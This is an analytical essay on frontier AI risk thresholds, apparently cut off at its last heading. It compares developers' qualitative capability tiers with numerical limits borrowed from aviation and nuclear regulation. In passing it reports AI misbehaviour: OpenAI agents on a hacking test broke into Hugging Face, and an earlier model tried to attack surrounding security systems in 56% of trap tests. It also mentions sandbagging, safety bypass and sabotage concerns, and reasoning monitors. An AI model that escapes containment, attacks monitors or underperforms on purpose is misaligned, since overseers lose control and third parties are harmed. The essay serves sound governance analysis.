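# Setting risk thresholds for advanced AI: qualitative tiers, numerical limits, and who should decide

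## What a risk threshold is

A risk threshold is a limit, fixed in advance, on how likely and how severe a harm may be before the people responsible for a technology must add protections or stop. Aviation and nuclear power regulators write such limits as numbers, but most developers of frontier AI (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time) do not. Since September 2023, a growing number of these developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on when a model becomes too dangerous to develop or release without further protection. These frameworks mostly describe what a model can do rather than how much harm it is likely to cause. AI policy researchers disagree about whether such descriptions are good enough and whether companies should be the ones to write them.

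### A decision to release

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6 Astra, a model that could help an attacker break into computer systems. In August it wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)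 reports that the company planned to keep the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers.

Such protections make an attack less likely, but they sometimes fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI. Trusted testers can also misuse their access or lose control of their accounts. So by releasing Astra, OpenAI accepted some chance that the model would contribute to a serious attack, and it would have accepted that chance even if it had published nothing about it.

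Suppose a company would release a model that its experts gave a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a disaster, but would hold back one that they gave a one-in-ten chance. Its decision changes somewhere between those figures, so the company has a limit even if nobody there has tried to locate it. An unwritten limit can drift from one release to the next without anyone noticing, whether under commercial pressure or because different people are making the decision.

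OpenAI states its standard in words, not numbers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks by a nonprofit that studies the safety of frontier models, quotes the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The phrase doesn't specify how much risk may remain. Companies use similar wording when they decide to delay a release. In November 2026, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that at each stage it judges whether its combined protections "are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and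 security progress by January". Companies evidently can stop a release based on such standards, but an outsider would struggle to predict when they will.

### Risk, threshold and safeguard

Risk here means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Ziosi and colleagues take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety. They contrast it with the broader definition in ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on objectives and can include opportunities. A limit on risk in the narrower sense needs to account for both likelihood and severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people has the same expected toll as a process certain to kill one person every year, but a society might reasonably tolerate one and forbid the other.

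A threshold is a point fixed in advance, beyond which a developer must add safeguards or halt. Fixing it in advance gives the developer time to prepare. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that developers may need considerable time and money to deal with weapons-related and advanced cyber risks. A company that first considers these risks after finishing a model also has a product ready to release, which gives it a reason to judge the danger tolerable.

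A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. For example, developers restrict who may use a model, monitor its use, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards "inherent" and the risk after them "residual".

Astra shows why the difference matters. OpenAI released the model even though it had crossed the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's framework allows this because crossing the threshold only means that stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI so had to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough, which meant judging the residual risk. Much of the argument over thresholds is about how to make that judgement.

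### What a threshold can measure

Developers and regulators have mainly considered three quantities, or metrics, on which to set a threshold: training compute, capability and risk.

Training compute is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. The developer can forecast it before training begins and measure it without testing the model. So far, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so compute gives some indication of danger, though an imprecise one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that better algorithms may allow developers to build high-risk systems with less compute than people once believed, so a compute threshold can miss small dangerous models. It can also burden evaluators with large harmless ones. Compute was an early test of which models fell under frontier AI regulation, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it as an example of how a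 proxy can go wrong. The Forum advises using compute as an initial filter, an easy way to choose which models deserve a closer look.

Capability is what a model can do. The Forum's example is a system that gives clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Evaluators measure capability by setting the model tasks, or by having people attempt a task with and without its help. This takes more work than counting computation and can start only once there is a model to test, but capability is more closely tied to harm than computation is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves. A good test can establish that a capability exists, but the likelihood and severity of harm depend on who wants to use it, against what target, and how well that target is defended.

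An estimate of risk has to take in all of this, and a made-up case shows how much compute and capability leave out. Jackson and colleagues describe models of AI-assisted cyberattack, built by another team, that estimate an AI system's effect on the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the size of the damage. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack hospitals five times a year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and a success does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is

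200 × 5 × 0.01 × $2 million = $20 million a year.

Suppose a developer now releases a model that triples the success rate of any group that uses it. If every group gets access, expected damage rises to $60 million. If access controls keep half the groups out, it rises to $40 million. If the hospitals first use the model to find and repair their own flaws, and the success rate drops to one in two hundred, expected damage falls to $10 million, below its level before the release. The model's capability and training compute are the same in each case, so a threshold based on either would not distinguish between these releases.

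The metrics that are easier to measure are weaker proxies for harm because they leave out more of the world outside the laboratory, where data are poorest. Developers can easily measure the compute they use on their own machines, and evaluators can test a model's capabilities in a laboratory. Risk also depends on attackers, defenders and victims, whom no developer controls and few can observe. The Frontier Model Forum grants that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society, but judges them hard to implement at present because historical data are lacking and AI systems may fail in unprecedented ways. It calls capability thresholds an effective compromise.

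Thresholds can also be based on other metrics. Meta, for example, starts from an outcome it regards as intolerable, writes scenarios that lead to it, and asks whether its model would uniquely enable one of them. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) also lists deployment context and a system's level of autonomy. The main dispute is over whether to base thresholds on capability or risk.

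### Metric and form are separate choices

A threshold has a metric (what it measures) and a form (how its author expresses it). The form can be words, a range or a number, and in principle any metric can take any of these forms. The table gives invented examples.

| Metric | In words | As a range | As a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can give a novice substantial help towards a weapon | The model solves between 50% and 70% of a set of hacking tasks | The model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks |
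| Risk | The remaining risk is low | The yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | The yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000 |

Real frameworks are more varied than the debate suggests. METR singles out the developers xAI and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which attach numbers to capability. A single threshold can also mix numbers with qualitative terms, since risk combines severity and likelihood. OpenAI defines "severe harm" partly in numbers, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but describes likelihood only as a "meaningful" increase in risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, gives the definition partial credit and faults OpenAI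 for not explicitly linking its capability thresholds to that definition.

Separating metric from form makes the arguments easier to judge. A common objection to numerical limits is that nobody can reliably estimate the risk from an AI model. If that is true, it also counts against the verdict "the remaining risk is low", which is a less exact estimate of risk, so the objection is to the threshold's metric rather than its form. Critics of verbal thresholds complain that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce (uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance at a task compared with other available tools). A developer could answer that complaint with a benchmark score, but the score would not show how much harm to expect.

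The debate is mostly between qualitative capability tiers and numerical risk limits. Tiers are ranked levels, each with its own required safeguards. Numerical capability thresholds have fewer defenders, partly because models soon reach the top of a benchmark's scale and a single score can combine quite different abilities. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility while the science is young. A qualitative risk threshold still requires the difficult work of estimating risk, but lacks the precision that might have justified the effort. Advocates of risk thresholds also usually have industries like aviation in mind, where the American regulator caps the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour. The Frontier Model Forum describes risk thresholds as typically containing a probability estimate.

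### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute.

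*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". In the extreme, the company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

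The companies may base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the context of deployment or other relevant factors, as long as it is "possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". By December 2025, METR had counted four further signatories and twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

That choice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the promise, in which the companies undertook to proceed only if residual risks would stay below their thresholds. Most safeguards reduce the chance that someone will exploit a model's capability, but not the capability itself. A company whose threshold is a level of capability therefore can't compare its residual risk directly with that threshold, and must judge separately whether its safeguards suffice. At the summit's close, the UK government announced that 27 nations had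 made a looser promise of their own, to develop shared risk thresholds.

### What form, and who decides

The Seoul summit left two questions open. The first is what form a threshold should take, especially whether capability tiers described in words are enough or developers need numerical limits on risk. The second is whether developers, governments, standards bodies or some wider panel should set it. Both questions involve values as well as measurement, because any threshold reflects a judgement about how safe is safe enough. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants in a workshop held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD at the summit in France warned that a probability can hide the value judgements behind it.

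The form a threshold should take depends partly on who checks it, because they need a form they can check. A company that both sets and applies its own threshold can manage with a word like "sufficient", since the people who wrote the word can also interpret it, but they have an interest in how it is interpreted. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold, and concludes that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. A regulator that orders a delay over a company's objection will need its own evidence that the model crossed the threshold. This does not automatically favour numerical thresholds, because a government institute can rerun a capability test but may be unable to reproduce a probability that a company drew from a private risk model.

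## The case for qualitative tiers

The companies that use qualitative tiers are also their main advocates. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out the argument in two papers in 2025. The Forum argues that developers can already test what a model can do, though it doesn't claim that a tier measures risk. It says any figure for the resulting harm would be imprecise and rest largely on expert opinion. A written description of a dangerous capability is also useful before anyone has built a model that has it.

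### Why developers prefer tiers

Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly from records of how often components fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts this with frontier AI, where the few numerical estimates often come from consulting experts. Aviation regulators deal mostly with unintended failures, whereas much of the danger from AI comes from people who mean to cause harm and will look for ways around safeguards. A general-purpose model also has no single use to analyse, since the biological knowledge that helps one team discover a drug may help another make a weapon.

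Testing a model's capabilities is a narrower task than estimating risk. Testers can check whether a model can break into a well-defended web browser without knowing how many criminals would like to do the same or how quickly the browser's makers would fix the flaw. The result can still be misleading because testers may miss some of what the model can do, but other testers can repeat the test.

Developers can also set tiers before a capability exists or causes harm. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and none of its models reached the Critical level for cybersecurity until the summer of 2026. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure, in which a developer must take certain steps if a model has a certain ability. A developer that works this way avoids paying for safeguards years too early or starting on them only after the danger has arrived.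 A risk estimate made in 2023 would have helped OpenAI little in 2026, because it would have depended on attackers, defences and safeguards that nobody could yet describe.

The Forum's remaining argument is that tiers help developers decide what to test and what to block, while a yearly probability of one in 100,000 would not. Developers set their tiers through threat modelling, in which analysts start from a disaster or from something a model can do, and trace the steps that connect the two. The finished scenario identifies the attacker, the tasks the attacker would need help with and the other tools involved. Testers can turn those tasks into evaluations, and engineers can decide which requests to block.

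These arguments are good, but they support only half of what a framework does. The Forum distinguishes an "enabling capability threshold", which identifies models that could cause extreme harm if released without further protection, from an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", which determines whether a model with that capability is safe enough to release or train further. The developer can test for the capability. To decide whether the model is safe enough, it must combine the test results with the expected strength of its safeguards and society's ability to withstand an attack. The same shortage of data that led it to avoid risk estimates makes this difficult. Other companies describe this decision in terms as open-ended as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". Microsoft asks whether its measures "effectively reduce potential harms", and Amazon asks whether its safeguards "appropriately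 mitigate the risks".

Another drawback of relying on tests is that dangers without good tests may not get a tier. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions a danger must meet before OpenAI treats a capability as relevant to its framework, including that the danger be measurable. OpenAI puts less understood abilities into separate "Research Categories" while it works on ways to assess them. These include a model's ability to copy itself without help, to bypass safety mechanisms, and to underperform on purpose when tested. It's hard to see how OpenAI could write a workable tier for something it can't assess, but a model's ability to underperform on purpose would undermine the tests for all the other abilities.

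### Tiers for biological and chemical weapons

The Forum gives two typical scenarios for this domain: a model helps people of low or moderate skill develop a known chemical weapon, or it helps highly skilled people develop a new biological one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a threshold for each, called CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
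|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and use it | "Functionally substitute" for expertise that perhaps a few hundred specialists have |
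| What Anthropic itself plans | Keep or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the likeliest threats |
| What Anthropic recommends for the whole industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-funded attackers too, probably with much tighter security against theft of the model |

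The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also employs people to attack its safeguards, pays outsiders who find ways through them, and uses security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

The policy is precise about the people and weapons involved, but much less precise about the evidence. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it describes the threshold in advance and leaves the test until later. This approach is weaker than the Forum's argument suggests, since much of the appeal of capability tiers was that developers could test for them.

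OpenAI also has two levels for biological and chemical capabilities, High and Critical. Its current framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. In June 2025, as its models came close to the High level for biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, wider testing and additional security controls. Google calls its tiers "Critical Capability Levels". In the version the Forum described in mid-2025, Google presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did.

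A phrase such as "significantly help" also needs a baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Microsoft and Amazon use the tools and research now available. Suppose a rival has already released a model that can replace a weapons specialist, and Anthropic and Microsoft each build one just as good. Anthropic's model would cross its threshold, but Microsoft's might not, because it adds little to what attackers can already get. In 2025, Google allowed itself to relax security for a model whose abilities were no different from those of widely available models, as long as those models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

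### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it couldn't rule this out for Astra, and said so publicly the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence was a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. Before the doubt was resolved, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions through software tools. The monitors examine the reasoning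 the model writes out as it works, and can alert security staff to interrupt it.

These steps delayed work and required more computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. Staff are expected to pause an activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

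The tier was only part of the reason OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI cites both Astra's results and an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The extra monitoring of Astra, though, dates from the finding of 7 August.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to drop "cannot rule out" and declare Astra Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported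 flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built one attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

This evidence is impressive, but it doesn't settle the question without some interpretation. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system. It is reasonable to infer that a model able to do this could break into many others, but the announcement doesn't demonstrate it. The announcement also paraphrases the threshold, replacing the framework's "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". Axios reported that OpenAI's vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese, used the same phrase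 with reporters. A model could meet that description while a person still chose its targets or helped when it got stuck. OpenAI also didn't specify which of the two conditions Astra had met.

In each case, OpenAI chose the more burdensome interpretation. A company that wanted to keep its model at the High level could have used the same gaps in the wording to argue that two systems are not "many."

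To release Astra, OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its protections, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring had to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse, about one in twelve. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

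OpenAI warned that monitoring under the Critical rating might stop users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Only testers could use the advanced cyber features at first, but OpenAI planned to give access to more people working on defence.

### Claude Opus 5.5, between two tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, so its policy called for the ASL-3 protections. Under the current policy, a model that crosses CB-2 needs equally strong protections over a wider range of uses, and Anthropic must study the most likely routes to a novel weapon and share its advice with policymakers. This plan doesn't require Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

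The two thresholds require different kinds of evidence. Researchers could study CB-1 by recruiting people with science degrees, giving half of them access to the model, and comparing how far each group gets with harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. Someone would still have to decide how big a difference is "significant", but they could base that decision on a measurement.

No comparable trial is possible for CB-2. It would need a well-funded team to design, test, produce and spread a new weapon capable of doing as much damage as COVID-19, and a second team to attempt the same with the AI models of 2023. Evaluators can only test parts of the process separately and ask specialists to judge their combined effect. Anthropic's definition, which it revised in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely, depends on the whole process from design to dissemination. A model might therefore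 outperform specialists at design but stay below the threshold because it gives little help with production. Whether the threshold is in the right place depends on how hard production is for such a team.

Anthropic has acknowledged similar difficulties elsewhere. In February 2026 it judged that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026), in its public log of changes to the policy, said that ruling this out had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models of this strength. OpenAI similarly tightened security around Astra on the basis of a doubt.

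The best available answer to borderline cases seems to be for developers to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever they can't show that it hasn't. An imprecise test then leads to unnecessary safeguards more often than to missing ones. This rule works less well when the safeguards are costly enough to give the developer a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

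### Numbers inside verbal frameworks

Developers who prefer qualitative tiers still use some numbers. Anthropic's footnotes to CB-2 mention hundreds of specialists and millions of dollars, and its threshold for automated AI research comes close to a numerical limit on capability.

A model, or a company's models together, can cross that threshold in either of two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for the pace of AI progress to double, compared with both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the best pace it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

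Anthropic illustrates what "double" means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation as the year before, and that better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as effective. Effective computation then grows by

3 × 3 = 9 times a year.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective computation would have to grow by

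9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

Someone who took "double" to mean twice the yearly multiple would have expected 18, a far lower threshold. An earlier version of the policy could also have been read to mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity, which is easier to achieve because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. Readers noticed the ambiguity, and Anthropic removed it in April 2026.

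Even with the arithmetic settled, it was still debatable whether Anthropic had met the threshold that November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two documents that the company issued within a day of each other. In an amendment to its prospectus for investors, filed on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because the report concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this, because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

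Anthropic treated a numerical threshold as crossed on the basis of a forecast. It had to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe, and how much of the difference was due to automation. Another company with identical records might have decided to wait. But the number did make the claim more definite, and critics can check it in a year, whereas an announcement that research had "dramatically accelerated" would be much harder to prove wrong.

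The consequences of crossing the threshold are also described in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious research projects on security, central logs of all critical AI development work, and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic must also publish a report on its progress and submit it to at least one outside reviewer.

### How far the words can stretch

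The most common objection to tiers is that developers can interpret words such as "significant" and "meaningful" to suit themselves. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes this objection more precise by treating a safety framework as an instrument for measuring catastrophic risk. The framework should be valid, so that a higher tier indicates more danger, and reliable, so that different evaluators would put the same model in the same tier. Kasirzadeh is especially concerned about false negatives, in which a developer puts a dangerous model in too low a tier and releases it with too little protection.

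Kasirzadeh was writing about the first version of Anthropic's policy, which used a series of safety levels but had yet to define the higher ones. She feared that the undefined levels would keep changing and let developers put off hard decisions. Anthropic has since stopped organising its recommendations around these levels. Her point about reliability still holds, and Anthropic more or less accepts it, warning that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like.

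Defenders of tiers can partly answer this objection by defining the words more carefully. "Basic technical background" is vague, but Anthropic's example of an undergraduate science degree narrows it a good deal. Publishing the definitions also helps because readers can spot ambiguities, as they did with the two meanings of "double". And a developer that has published a description such as OpenAI's Critical level can't easily ignore a model that has broken out of a hardened browser in its own tests, because other people would notice.

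Defenders of qualitative tiers can also point out that numerical limits are still open to dispute. Kasirzadeh herself asks why a catastrophe should begin at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and warns that a company might argue for the higher figure to put its system in a lower tier.

This reply is fair but incomplete. A company can raise a published numerical limit only in public, but it can change how it interprets "significant" without telling anyone.

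The objection is harder to answer when developers judge their safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. A commentary on the same revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and so commit OpenAI to little. The Astra release supports this criticism, since OpenAI published a refusal rate but no pass mark.

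Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* illustrates a related problem with verbal likelihoods. One of its main claims is that its models are "very unlikely" to have an undetected, severe and pervasive tendency to act against their developers' intentions. It supports this with four narrower claims, two that such a tendency is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reassurances can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but not if they all depend on the same tests. If the report gave rough numbers, readers could at least check whether the narrower claims combine to support the main one.

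Arguments of this kind are becoming more important. Anthropic now asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models are safe, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe. Such arguments are better than a bare verdict of "sufficient" because a reviewer can challenge a particular premise. But neither company has specified how strong the argument must be.

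### Equal tiers, unequal risks

Two models with the same rating in different domains may pose very different risks. Suppose a model in the top tier for biological risk has, after safeguards, a one-in-10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. Another model, in the top tier for cyber risk, has a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year from the first model and one from the second. Both developers could describe their safeguards as sufficient, and readers couldn't see the difference from the tiers.

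Real definitions differ by a similar amount. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, which killed millions, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard numerical definition of severity.

A defender of tiers could answer that they aren't meant for such comparisons. The staff responsible for biological risks need to know what to do about a particular model, and their safeguards have little in common with those against hacking. Both points are true, but a company has one safety budget, and monitoring that uses a fifth as much computation as the work it monitors must compete with other protections for money. Somebody has to compare the risks, at least roughly, to divide that budget sensibly.

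Having few tiers also hides differences within a domain. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, and its 2025 revision kept only High and Critical. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the loss of Low and Medium, because they had given people a scale for discussing how dangerous a model was becoming. He conceded that the two levels might seem to have no function, since OpenAI was willing to release any model that stayed within them.

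### What capability leaves out

Capability thresholds do not account for the number of attackers or the state of defences, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that they may not capture how people use a system after its release. It responds that developers consider this at the next stage, when they decide whether to deploy. Meta, for instance, considers whether it will keep a model closed, offer it to a limited group or publish its weights for anyone to download. OpenAI similarly limited who could use Astra's cyber features.

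That works for a single release, but risks can also build up across many. Kasirzadeh points out that several models, each below the threshold, might together enable a catastrophe that none could cause alone. The Forum describes a related danger, "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little to what attackers can already do, but the additions accumulate. A developer that checks its own models one at a time would not notice either problem.

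The Hugging Face breach showed that models below the top tier can also do real damage. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when its agents broke into another company's systems. The breach required no malicious user and depended on where the agents were running and how well OpenAI had contained them. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its released products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach, but it had not been monitoring every run that used tools in its research systems.

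In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a new version was under way. Some of OpenAI's changes since then depend on where a model is running as well as on its tier. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and monitoring all internal deployments in which they could use tools.

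## How nuclear, aviation and shipping regulators set numerical limits

The aviation and nuclear figures measure quite different things, and regulators seldom base a decision on a number alone. The comparison with AI therefore depends on the units of each figure and on what happens to a company that exceeds it. Advocates of numerical limits on AI risk sometimes leave out one or the other.

### One in a billion flight-hours

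The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires aircraft makers to show that any catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a state caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour, or less.

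This applies to each failure condition separately, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose an airline model sells 1,000 aircraft, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet flies 90 million hours in total, so a failure condition exactly at the limit would occur on average

90 million × 1 in a billion = 0.09 times,

which means probably never. But if the model had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, they would cause about nine accidents between them.

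Regulators originally derived the most quoted figure in this debate, one in a billion per flight-hour, from accident rates. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system faults should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours. Checking every possible failure against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 catastrophic conditions, a convenient round number, and gave each an equal share of one in a billion. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the same numbers.

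The FAA doesn't consider it sufficient to meet the numerical limit. Manufacturers generally may not let any single fault cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. The FAA also won't accept a calculation that meets the limit if experience suggests the failure can happen. The number appears only in optional guidance, while the binding regulation uses the words "extremely improbable".

### A person's risk and a reactor's

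In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler and two colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed limits in several industries. They report that UK regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death from a nuclear plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues give the unit as "per plant-year", or one year of one plant's operation. The figure is the chance that a particular person is killed, though it could be misread as the chance that the plant has a fatal accident. Suppose a plant has a one-in-two-million chance each year of an accident that would kill everyone in the nearest town. Each resident's risk is low enough to be broadly acceptable, whether the town has 100 residents or 100,000.

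In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals that compare a plant's risk with the risks people already face. Under the main goal, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people generally face, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a Sandia National Laboratories review of limits in many industries. If the ordinary risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, the plant may add at most 5 in 10 million. The NRC applies this goal to individuals within a mile of the plant and has a separate goal for the population within 50 miles.

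The NRC also aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. This objective uses a proxy for harm rather than deaths, since core damage may not release radiation. In that respect it resembles a capability threshold, although it includes a probability.

| Limit | What it counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation: 1 in a billion | One catastrophic failure condition | Per flight-hour |
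| UK nuclear: 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The death of a particular member of the public | Per year of a plant's operation |
| US nuclear: 0.1% | The plant's addition to a nearby person's risk of sudden accidental death | Share of the existing yearly risk |
| US nuclear: 1 in 10,000 | Damage to a reactor's core | Per reactor-year |

An AI company that promised to meet "the nuclear standard" would have to specify which of these it meant.

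### Limits on large accidents

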